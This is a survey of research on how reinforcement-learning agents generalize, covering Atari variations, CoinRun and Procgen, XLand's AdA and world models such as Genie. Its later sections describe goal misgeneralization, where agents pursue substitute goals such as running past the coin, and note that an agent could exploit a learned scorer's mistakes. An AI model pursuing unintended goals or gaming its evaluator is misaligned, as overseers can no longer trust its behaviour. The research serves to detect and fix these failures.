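Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, answered that objection by making the games easier, or at least no harder for a person. They had no access to the games' source code, so they changed values in the console's memory while the games ran. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In one version of Freeway, all the cars stand still. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey, they removed the monkeys and the coconuts that kill her. Other variations only recolour an object or shift it by a few pixels.

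They tested six standard algorithms: DQN, two later refinements of it (MDQN and i-DQN), C51, PPO and IMPALA. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and then played 32 variations of 17 games with no further learning. C51 agents were available for only some of the games. The table gives scores for three of the algorithms before and after the change. Each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, which limits the influence of outliers.

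| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: player's boxer turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
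| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |

Every algorithm's overall performance dropped substantially. IMPALA held up best and stayed above the human reference on average, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 variations that Blüml and colleagues compared with human play. PPO's performance barely changed with the displaced shields, however, and in a variation of Asterix two algorithms scored far more points than in the original.

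For the comparison with people, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 participants online, at least eight for each of 15 games. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. Average scores were higher on the variation for 13 of the 15 games, including all six in the table, and the rise was very large for 11 of them. The exceptions were Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze and Bank Heist with police cars that constantly chase the player, which does not seem to be a simplification. Every algorithm tested on that version of Bank Heist scored zero.

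The comparison favours people because they always played the variation last, after more practice, and could keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents could not learn at all. Some of the human improvement may therefore reflect practice. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, though, because a player who can cross a busy road needs no extra practice to cross one where nothing moves.

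Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list or map of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most still did much worse when the game's behaviour changed. The most robust type, which uses decision trees, lost less than 30 percent of its performance on 9 of the 15 games.

The failure in Kangaroo may differ in kind from the others. The original game also awards points for punching enemies, and Blüml and colleagues observe that agents focus on this and neglect the rescue. Without enemies, that habit earns nothing, but it was a reasonable response to the score the agents had trained on. Machado and colleagues had already warned that an agent can collect small rewards in a loop while ignoring what a person would consider the point of the game.

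### The shortcut in Pong

Pong, a simple table-tennis game, clearly shows how an agent can learn something other than the intended skill. The computer opponent always moves its paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. An agent can learn to position its own paddle by watching the opponent's, and in ordinary Pong this works extremely well. Researchers call such a strategy a shortcut because it depends on a coincidence of the training environment that has little to do with the task.

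To test whether Pong agents were relying on the opponent's paddle, Blüml and colleagues froze it whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent, which they detected from the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. The ball behaved as before and stayed in full view, so an agent that was following the ball would have lost nothing. Five of the six algorithms went from winning to losing heavily. i-DQN, for example, fell from 19 points ahead to 18 behind.

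Looking inside the network would not have revealed this. A common technique highlights the parts of the picture that most influence an agent's decision. For PPO agents in Pong, it highlights the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for a competent player. The technique shows where the relevant information is but not how the agent uses it.

IMPALA had the second-lowest score of the six agents in standard Pong, finishing only 9 points ahead, but it was the only one that still won against the frozen opponent. Someone choosing the agent with the highest benchmark score would therefore have missed the one that coped best with the change.

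### What the scores were evidence for

Mnih and colleagues, who introduced DQN in 2015, wrote that agents in complex settings must learn representations of what they see and use them to "generalize past experience to new situations". The tests on other modes and the simplified games showed that, at least for the standard algorithms, the human-level scores that followed were not a sign of such generalization or of human-like understanding, though it had been natural to read them that way. Blüml and colleagues did not test MuZero or Agent57, so their result is only suggestive for the record holders. Their title is also broader than their finding, since they define intelligence, for this purpose, as the ability to adapt to simplified versions of a task.

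Bellemare and colleagues built the benchmark to evaluate and compare methods, and training a new agent on each game is reasonable for that purpose. An algorithm that learns boxing, skiing and maze games without redesign is a general method, even if the individual agents fail when a game's appearance changes slightly. MuZero supports this view, because the same algorithm also matched the best existing program at Go, chess and shogi. The Atari results also temper the worry that someone could apply a general method to a harmful task, because training might take billions of frames and the resulting specialist might fail if the real setting differed from the simulation.

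The defence would be stronger if researchers had kept to the original rules. Bellemare and colleagues adjusted their methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others. The agents still trained on each test game, but the methods had not been adjusted on those games. This exposed the weakness of at least one method, which relied on detecting objects and did reasonably well on the first five games but much worse on the rest. Machado and colleagues found that later researchers applied the rule inconsistently. Some chose their settings using the whole collection of games, and others tuned them separately for each game. Transfer was also part of the benchmark's purpose, since Bellemare and colleagues had listed it in 2012 among the research problems that their software posed.

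## Procedurally generated levels: CoinRun and Procgen

Most Atari agents were tested on the same game they had trained on, so researchers had to alter the game afterwards to find out what the agents had learned. A more direct method is to hold out some of a game's levels before training, as the organisers of GVGAI's learning track did.

### Sonic the Hedgehog

OpenAI researchers tried this with Sonic the Hedgehog, a series of platform games in which the player runs and jumps towards the right-hand end of each level. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) took 58 levels from three of the games and held out 11 for testing. The held-out levels mostly reused objects and scenery from the other 47 in new layouts. Agents could practise on each held-out level for a million timesteps, or about 18 hours of play. Each agent's score was its average over that whole period, so faster learners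 scored higher. Reaching the end of a level earned 9,000 points, plus up to 1,000 for speed.

PPO, one of the standard algorithms from the Atari tests, averaged 1,489 points when it started from scratch on each held-out level and 3,128 when Nichol and colleagues first trained it on the other 47 levels. That is clear transfer, but it depended on the algorithm. Rainbow, a refinement of DQN, improved only from 2,749 to 2,969, which could be noise. Four people who had practised for two hours on the training levels averaged 7,438 over an hour on each held-out level.

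According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), 229 teams submitted programs to the public contest that followed, and the best of them played 11 new Sonic levels that skilled designers had built for the final. The winning agent, which had been pre-trained on dozens of other Sonic levels, scored 4,692, compared with 4,070 for OpenAI's own pre-trained version of PPO. The runner-up, a well-tuned algorithm that started from scratch on each level, nearly matched the winner with 4,446. Its developers had found that pre-training made their method worse.

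Dozens of levels may have been too few to learn from. To test this, researchers needed a game with far more levels than human designers could build.

### How many levels an agent needs

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, the platform game with generated levels that Chollet later discussed. The character starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right without touching monsters or other obstacles. The coin is the only source of reward. Each level comes from a seed, a number that fixes all the generator's random choices, and there are about four billion seeds.

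Their experiment became standard. The researchers generate N levels and train an agent on only those. They then stop its learning and measure the generalisation gap between the training levels and new levels from the same generator. They repeat this for larger values of N and plot the results.

Cobbe and colleagues trained every agent for 256 million timesteps, regardless of the size of its training set, and ran the experiment five times with different levels. They compared the small network that DQN had used on Atari with a deeper one from IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

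| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network nearly closed this gap, while the small network's gap was still almost 12 points. The small network's gap later narrowed partly because it did worse on the training levels, so the gap is hard to interpret without both scores.

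Other games need more training levels. In RandomMazes, where the player sees only nearby cells, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99 percent of them but only 87 percent of new ones. It took about 64,000 training mazes to close the gap.

Cobbe and colleagues also improved performance on new levels without adding more training levels. Using 500 CoinRun levels, they tried the two precautions against overfitting that Farebrother and colleagues had used on Atari. They also tried covering random parts of the screen with coloured rectangles during training, and rescaling the signals inside the network. Each helped, but combining several added little. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of them. This fits the GVGAI result in Seaquest, where the game itself was random.

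### Sixteen generated games

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. As on Atari, they trained a separate agent for each game. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to score as well on new levels as on training levels. Beyond a certain size, larger training sets often raised scores on the training levels too. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that in a varied set of levels, the easier ones prepare the agent for the harder ones.

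Making the deeper network two and then four times wider helped it learn faster and score higher on new levels. The small network that had been good enough for Atari almost completely failed to train, which suggests that a game that hardly changes is much easier to learn.

Another experiment imitated Atari more directly by having agents play a fixed sequence of levels, moving on when they completed one and returning to the first when they failed. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, which gave what Cobbe and colleagues call an "illusion of meaningful progress". Testing the agents on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general.

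Because training on many sets of levels takes a lot of compute, the paper recommends using a single set of 500 levels, or 200 on an easier setting. Researchers still use the 200-level version, for example in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

The reported gaps between scores on training levels and new levels can be hard to interpret. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) points out that researchers rarely report what random play would score on the same levels. Keshari measured this for eight Procgen games and compared it with the scores of agents trained for 8 million timesteps, about a third of the usual amount for the easier setting. In Heist, a maze game, the agents averaged 2.88 on new levels, while random play averaged 3.15. Training for 25 million timesteps raised the agents'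 score on the training levels to 6.94 but did not improve their score on new levels.

The result can also depend on how the tester chooses actions from a policy. A policy of this kind gives each action a probability, and the tester can either sample from those probabilities or always take the most probable action. In Miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari checked the code behind eleven earlier projects that tested agents on held-out levels. All eleven used sampling for agents of this type, but only two set it explicitly. The choice should matter less for agents that have trained long enough to give one action nearly all the probability.

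### Levels from a different designer

In the CoinRun and Procgen experiments, training and test levels came from the same generator. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues had already tried a harder test in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018). They wrote level generators for four GVGAI games, trained A2C agents on an endless supply of new levels, and then tested the agents on each game's five human-designed levels.

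In Frogs, the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top of the screen. Agents won 57 percent of their attempts on new generated levels at full difficulty, but none on the human-designed levels. These agents had trained on levels that became slightly harder after each win and slightly easier after each loss. Agents that trained only at full difficulty learned nothing.

Results were much better on Solarfox, a game about collecting gems under fire. An agent scored 32 on generated levels and between 22 and 44 on the human-designed ones, although this was a single training run.

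The Zelda results show that the source of the training levels can matter more than their number. Agents trained on four human-designed levels scored 1.91 on the fifth, while the best agents trained on generated levels scored 0.96. On new generated levels at full difficulty, the agents trained on human-designed levels scored 2.37, while those trained on generated levels scored 4.28. Justesen and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the generator.

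Anyone who trained an agent for a harmful task in generated practice environments would face the same problem. Closing the gap would show that the agent could handle other environments from the same generator, but those might differ from a real target. Generating enough environments may also be difficult. Balla and colleagues note that creating thousands of levels may not be possible in real-world applications.

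### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent that scores badly on unfamiliar levels may have lost its skill, or it may be using that skill for something other than the intended task. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the second case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by moving the coin in CoinRun. They trained agents on 100,000 levels, far more than had closed the generalization gap in the original experiment, with the coin always in its usual place next to a wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided monsters and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

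Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The agent could still run, jump and avoid monsters in the altered levels, but the intended goal did not transfer because "reach the coin" and "go right" had called for the same behaviour throughout training. An agent can learn the wrong goal and still show no generalisation gap on ordinary held-out levels, since the coin is at the right-hand end of those too.

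A second test narrowed down what that goal was. The researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, and the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to those values. Someone who inspected only that part would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

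The paper also offers a formal way to tell a misdirected agent from an incompetent one. It compares how probable the agent's path τ would be under two hypotheses:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R, and the second over "devices" d, which are fixed rules for reacting to what is in front of the player. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each goal or device. If the agent earns little reward but p_agent is larger, it has misgeneralised its goal. Langosco and colleagues tried this on artificial paths in a small grid. The probability of being goal-directed was more than 99.9 percent for a path to the place where the goal used to be, and about 7 percent for one that mostly wandered at random. The sums quickly become too large to compute in complex games, so the diagnosis in CoinRun is based on the agent's visible behaviour.

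Even that behaviour needs a baseline, because an agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in their paper *CoinRun* (2023) and found that the trained agent collected the moved coin on 59.1 percent of levels. A crude program that only moved right and jumped at random collected it on 55.5 percent. The small difference may reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

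A capable agent with the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order and had trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced that bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, even though it could observe its own reward. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Shevlane and colleagues' distinction between capability and alignment evaluations therefore matters even in a game as simple as CoinRun.

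### Was the reward ambiguous?

A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent made no mistake, since nothing in its training distinguished the coin from the end of the level. A person who had learned the game without instructions might also have run right. Langosco and colleagues accept much of this. They write that when the training levels leave the goal ambiguous, failure is unavoidable unless the algorithm's built-in tendencies happen to match the goal the designers intended. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

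If ambiguity were the whole explanation, adding a few levels that separate the two goals should solve the problem, and in CoinRun it nearly did. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably, and randomising more levels helped further.

Teaching agents the intended goal has been harder in some other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and a substitute goal called for different behavior. In one game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was somewhere else in at least about 10 percent of training levels. The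 threshold was also about 10 percent in a game with keys and chests, and it was 1 percent in the third game.

Rare levels with the cheese away from the corner may not be enough to stop a mouse from learning to always go to the corner. If they make up 1 percent of levels, a mouse with that habit loses at most 1 percent of the available reward, so training that stops slightly short of the best possible policy can leave the habit in place.

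Shah and colleagues give an example in which the training rewards distinguished the intended goal from the one the agent pursued. The agent earned a point for each apple, lost one when a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although no shield had ever earned it a point. Agents that trained in episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

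The objection holds for the original CoinRun experiment, but it does not rule out goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct in all these cases. The agent learned the wrong goal because the training situations did too little to favour the intended one over others that happened to coincide with it. Developers of a complex system are unlikely to notice every such coincidence in advance.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy that does not require developers to know the substitute goal. Their method favours training levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice on those levels. The method taught the mouse to find the cheese even when such levels made up only 1 percent of the original supply, where standard training failed.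 However, one version did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests because it estimated the best achievable score badly. The method also needs a generator that can produce levels where the two goals conflict, and a correct reward on those levels.

Armstrong and colleagues report a different fix, a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI. The algorithm used images from the altered CoinRun levels, without any reward, to generate two possible goals. After a person picked the right one, the agent trained on it and collected 71.7 percent of the coins. This is an improvement, but it comes from the company's own test on a single game, and the method relied on a person to choose between the goals.

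Developers might also try to predict which goal an agent will adopt. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were consistent enough that, by giving each object a single score, the researchers could predict which object an agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Goals from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

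Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from the training history, but simple rules may not carry over between experiments. Shape usually influenced their agents more than colour, but colour had more influence in a maze test by Langosco and colleagues. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

### New levels and new games

Procgen tests agents on unseen levels "with the same underlying mechanics", as *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) puts it. An agent trained on CoinRun is tested on new arrangements of the same monsters, obstacles and coin, not on a different game such as Miner. Results across the suite's 16 games can therefore show that a learning method is general, but not that any of the trained agents is a general agent, let alone a general learner.

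*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that the organisers of a 2020 Procgen competition created four new games and held them out for evaluating the submissions. This prevented entrants from tailoring their methods to the test games, but it tested the methods rather than what an already trained agent could do in a game it had never seen.

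Transfer between games may also be harder than transfer between levels. Nichol and colleagues chose three similar Sonic games partly because they suspected that Atari games differ too much for practice on one to help much with another. A generator that varied the rules and goals as well as the layout could produce games with varying degrees of similarity, and researchers later built one for the XLand project.

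## XLand: learning a new game within one session

The XLand generator varies the landscape, the other players and the goal, so an agent can face a game it has never played. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues built it at the AI company DeepMind and described it in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Its landscapes are three-dimensional areas of floors and ramps, with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player has a first-person view and has access to its own goal but not the other players' goals.

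A goal is a statement about the world, built from relations such as near, on, see and hold. Two-player hide and seek needs only one line for each player:

```
seeker: see(me, opponent)
hider:  not(see(opponent, me))
```

A game lasts two minutes, or 900 steps, and a player earns a point at every step where its statement is true. Longer goals join several relations with "and" and "or". Stooke and colleagues calculate that goals with three alternatives of three relations each allow more than 10^37 different two-player games, before counting landscapes. The landscape also affects what a player must do to meet a goal. A player who has to be near a purple sphere may only need to stand still, or may have to search a maze or catch the sphere as it rolls away.

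Stooke and colleagues trained agents on about 700,000 games and tested them on held-out ones without further training. The final agent earned some reward in 95 percent of the generated test tasks, including every one that people could solve. This is a low bar, because satisfying the goal for a single step is enough to earn reward. The agent also averaged 585 points out of 900 on 42 hand-made tasks, which included versions of capture the flag and king of the hill.

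This agent could read its goal and act on it at once. It had no hidden rules to discover, because objects behaved the same way in every game.

### Several attempts at the same task

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules that change objects. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. The generator can hide some or all of these rules from the player. In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player must hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, while another destroys objects needed to make it. The player can only find the right pair by experimenting.

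The agent, AdA (short for "adaptive agent"), gets several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. After a trial the world returns to its starting state, but AdA keeps its memory of what it saw, what it did and the rewards it received. It loses that memory only when it moves on to a different task.

During training, AdA had between one and six trials per task, and reinforcement learning adjusted the network's weights to increase the total reward across them. A network that uses early trials to discover the rules gets more reward in later ones, so training favours networks that learn from recent experience. During testing the weights stay fixed, so any improvement between trials comes from memory. Researchers call this in-context adaptation, and a language model does something similar when it picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

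In Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA tried different combinations in its first trial or two. Once it found the right pair, it collected the objects more directly. With eight trials, its final score was close to that of a version trained on the hand-made test tasks.

AdA did not plan its experiments around the number of trials it had, though. It receives the number of remaining trials as an input, but its first-trial scores were the same whether it had one trial or eight. A more far-sighted player might sacrifice points early to gain information. Bauer and colleagues suggest that this may not be worthwhile in XLand, or that their training discouraged it by rewarding every trial, not just the last.

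### Choosing what to practise

More than 10^40 tasks are possible in this version of XLand. Bauer and colleagues generated a pool of 25 billion in advance by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent much, so the team used an automatic curriculum, which keeps selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's current ability.

Their main version keeps a store of 1,000 tasks on which AdA predicts its future reward badly. The prediction error at each step is

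|r + γ · v(s′) − v(s)|

where v(s) is the reward AdA expects from situation s onwards, and the other symbols mean the same as in DQN's formula. In the DQN example, the error would be 6.94 − 5 = 1.94. The curriculum averages these errors over the last trial only. Errors are normal while AdA is still exploring, but large errors at the end suggest that it has not mastered the task.

About four times in five, the procedure draws a new task from the pool and measures the error on it. The new task replaces the stored task with the smallest error if the new task's error is larger. The rest of the time, AdA trains on a stored task. The selected tasks became more complex as AdA improved, although nobody had programmed the curriculum to seek complexity. Agents that trained on tasks drawn at random did much worse.

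### AdA and human players

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the generator. AdA scored higher on more than 80 percent of them when it had more trials.

To compare AdA with people, the researchers designed 30 tasks by hand and recruited 100 players, who first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the kinds of rules in XLand. Each player played a given task in only one session, which had one, two, three, five or eight trials. Median scores rose with the number of trials for both AdA and the players. On most tasks, AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players' scores, particularly over the first few trials.

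This is better evidence that AdA improved as quickly as people than that it was equally skilled. Some players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. To allow for this, the researchers also rescaled each group's scores by that group's best, but that removes any real difference in skill too. They had also used results on these 30 tasks to choose the settings for their best agent. AdA had not trained on the tasks, but its developers knew them, which is the situation Chollet warned about.

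### Larger networks, longer memory and more tasks

Bauer and colleagues varied the size of the network's main component from 6 million to 265 million parameters (its adjustable numbers). Larger networks scored higher after the same number of training steps, and their advantage grew with the number of trials. But larger networks also needed more computation to run, and with the same total amount of computation, performance peaked at about 57 million parameters.

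Extending AdA's memory from 600 to 4,200 steps raised scores even with equal computation, mostly on the tasks where AdA was weakest. Increasing the pool from 200 million to 25 billion tasks also raised scores, and the larger of two networks benefited more.

The variety of tasks seemed to matter as well as their number. When every task took place in an empty room, networks with more than 42 million parameters did worse than smaller ones. With thousands of landscapes, performance kept improving with network size up to at least 75 million parameters. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups of agents had learned their initial behaviour from different teacher networks.

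The length of training sessions also limited how long AdA could keep learning. Agents trained with at most six trials per task stopped improving after about 13. When Bauer and colleagues raised the maximum to 24 and extended the memory to match, agents could keep improving in sessions of more than 30 minutes.

### A general learner, within XLand

AdA, like Laboratory C's system, is a general learner, which is closer to the generality that matters for risk than a high average score on known games. Its later trials show what it can learn after training ends. An evaluator who gave it only one attempt at each task would have underestimated what it could do on most of them.

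Learning within a session can also involve cooperation. Bauer and colleagues trained a second agent partly on two-player tasks, then had copies of it play new ones together. In one task, an opaque wall separated the copies, which had to pass objects over it in a particular order. Over several trials, they learned how to divide the work.

But these games were new only within narrow limits. The 1,000 generated test tasks had the same physics, objects and goal language as the training tasks, so success on them is close to what Chollet calls local generalisation. The researchers excluded exact copies of training games, but a test game could still closely resemble one.

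The hand-made tasks were a harder test because people had chosen them to require particular behaviours. Agents trained on generated levels of Frogs had failed completely on human-designed levels, whereas AdA learned to do well on many of the hand-made tasks. It failed on Spacer Tool, where the player must bring two objects together without lifting or touching them, which would destroy them, and so has to push them with a third object. Human players could solve this task. Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

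The researchers then let a human expert control AdA's character for the first trial while AdA watched through its own camera. AdA had never trained with demonstrations, but in one navigation task the demonstration corrected its habit of heading for the wrong cube. Demonstrations did not help in Spacer Tool or in Transform to Transport, where the player has to turn a fragile object into something safe to carry and then change it back. AdA had learned to discover which objects to combine but not how to invent a tool, and even the version trained directly on the hand-made tasks failed at both tasks.

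AdA could not receive most tasks from outside XLand, because its goal input has six entries: whether the goal is negated, the relation, and the shape and colour of two objects. That format cannot express a goal such as "find a fault in this software". AdA's fast learning also required extensive training. Its main training run took 100 billion steps, equivalent to at least a century of play at normal speed.

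The 2021 agent had shown another kind of transfer. Stooke and colleagues retrained it on new tasks for 100 million steps, which took about half an hour of computing. Its scores rose sharply, while agents trained from scratch for the same time often failed completely. At normal speed, 100 million steps would be about five months of play, so this kind of adaptation depends on a fast simulator.

### Worlds generated by a neural network

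XLand's programmers had to write every kind of object and relation it contains. A newer approach uses world models, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025). These are neural networks that produce a playable scene from a description and update the picture as the player acts. The abstract of a NeurIPS conference talk, *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, describes the prospect of training agents in an "unlimited curriculum" of such worlds.

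*SIMA 2* (2025) reports an early attempt to improve an agent through practice in generated worlds. Google DeepMind developed the agent, SIMA 2, mainly for commercial video games. It practised in urban scenes generated by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. A model based on Google's Gemini scored the attempts, and SIMA 2 then trained on its own experience. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, which the researchers had held out of training.

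SIMA 2's improvement transferred to a different kind of scenery, but Genie 3 generated both sets of scenes, and most of the tasks involved navigation. The result does not show that practice in generated worlds helps outside them. Unlike AdA, which learns within a session, SIMA 2 improved through further training.

Scoring is harder in these worlds than in XLand, where a program can check exactly whether a sphere is near a cube. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* explains that Genie 3 responds to the agent's actions without being given its goal. Another system therefore has to judge success, and an agent could learn to exploit that system's mistakes. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) treats the two approaches as complementary because world models supply more novelty, while programmed generators supply structured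 data and reliable checks.

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor in October 2026. Google DeepMind's page for the model lists worlds where agents can learn new skills as a future application. Genie 4 supports about a minute of continuous interaction, and details can drift during that time. One of AdA's trials would fit into a minute, but a full training session of six trials could last four minutes, and its hidden rules would have to stay the same throughout.

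Robotics offers more direct evidence on transfer, although the tasks are narrower. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) reports how the number of training scenes affected a robot controller's success in unfamiliar generated scenes. Before this training, the controller succeeded 9.6 percent of the time. After training on one scene, it succeeded 94.3 percent of the time in that scene and 53.2 percent in unfamiliar ones. After training on 50 scenes, it succeeded 80.5 percent of the time in those scenes and 77.9 percent in unfamiliar ones. The generalisation gap almost disappeared, as it had in CoinRun, though partly because the controller did worse on the training scenes.

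*Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), which is unrelated to Google DeepMind's Genie, uses a language model to build simulated scenes for training humanoid robots. It reports that skills learned from the simulated data carried over to real robots without further training. Because the real tasks involved the kind of object handling that the simulation was designed to imitate, this result is not evidence that practice in generated worlds makes a system better at learning unfamiliar kinds of task.

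## One network trained on many games and tasks

XLand's agents practised in worlds with the same physics and controls. Games by different designers have much less in common, and a network trained on several of them may get worse at one while it learns another. Researchers have nevertheless trained single networks on dozens of games, and later on hundreds, hoping to build general agents that would also learn new games faster.

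### Why tasks interfere

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps that reduce its error. Each step moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, which is the direction that increases the error fastest. If two games share a network, a step that reduces the error on one can increase it on the other. Luo and colleagues attribute this interference to conflicting gradients.

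Suppose that a tiny network with two weights, x and y, has to play both Lanterns and Ferry, and that its errors are:

Lanterns: (x − 3)² + (y − 1)²

Ferry: (x + 1)² + (y − 1)²

The best value of y is 1 for both games, but the best value of x is 3 for Lanterns and −1 for Ferry. Training starts with both weights at 0, where the error is 10 on Lanterns and 2 on Ferry. The gradients there are (−6, −2) for Lanterns and (2, −2) for Ferry. Subtracting a tenth of the Lanterns gradient moves the weights to (0.6, 0.2), which lowers the error on Lanterns to 6.4 but raises the error on Ferry to 3.2.

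Multiplying the gradients component by component and adding the results shows the conflict before the network is updated: (−6)(2) + (−2)(−2) = −8. When the sum is negative, a small step along one game's gradient to improve that game harms the other.

The usual approach is to add the two gradients together. In this example, that still raises Ferry's error, to 2.32, because the Lanterns gradient is larger. Gradient surgery first removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. The step then leads to (0.32, 0.64), and both errors fall, to about 7.31 for Lanterns and 1.87 for Ferry. The two games still need different values of x, but a network with more weights could avoid this conflict by using different weights for each game.

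Unequal reward scales make the problem worse. A system that learns to predict its score, as DQN does, makes larger errors in games with larger scores. If Lanterns awarded ten times as many points for the same play, the squared errors in that game would be 100 times as large, and training would adjust the shared weights almost entirely to suit Lanterns. DQN's developers limited every reward to between −1 and 1, but an agent trained this way cannot distinguish a small reward from a large one.

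Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind applied PopArt to this problem in 2018. PopArt instead keeps a running average and standard deviation of the returns in each game and trains the network to predict normalised values. If the average is 50 points and the standard deviation is 10, a prediction of 70 points becomes 2. If the agent improves and the average and standard deviation rise to 60 and 20, the same prediction becomes 0.5. PopArt adjusts the network's last layer at the same time, so that its prediction in points stays at 70 and the change of scale does not undo what it has learned.

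Hessel and colleagues added PopArt to IMPALA and trained one network on 57 Atari games. Its median human-normalised score was about 110%, compared with about 60% for IMPALA alone. This was a general agent, but it was tested only on games it had trained on.

### Learning from specialists

Another way to reduce interference is to train a separate network on each game, then train one network to imitate them all. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov did this with DQNs on several Atari games in Actor-Mimic (2015). Differences in scoring between games mattered much less, because the single network copied how strongly each DQN favored each action instead of predicting points. Using this network as the starting point for new games clearly sped up learning on Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball, but did little for some others.

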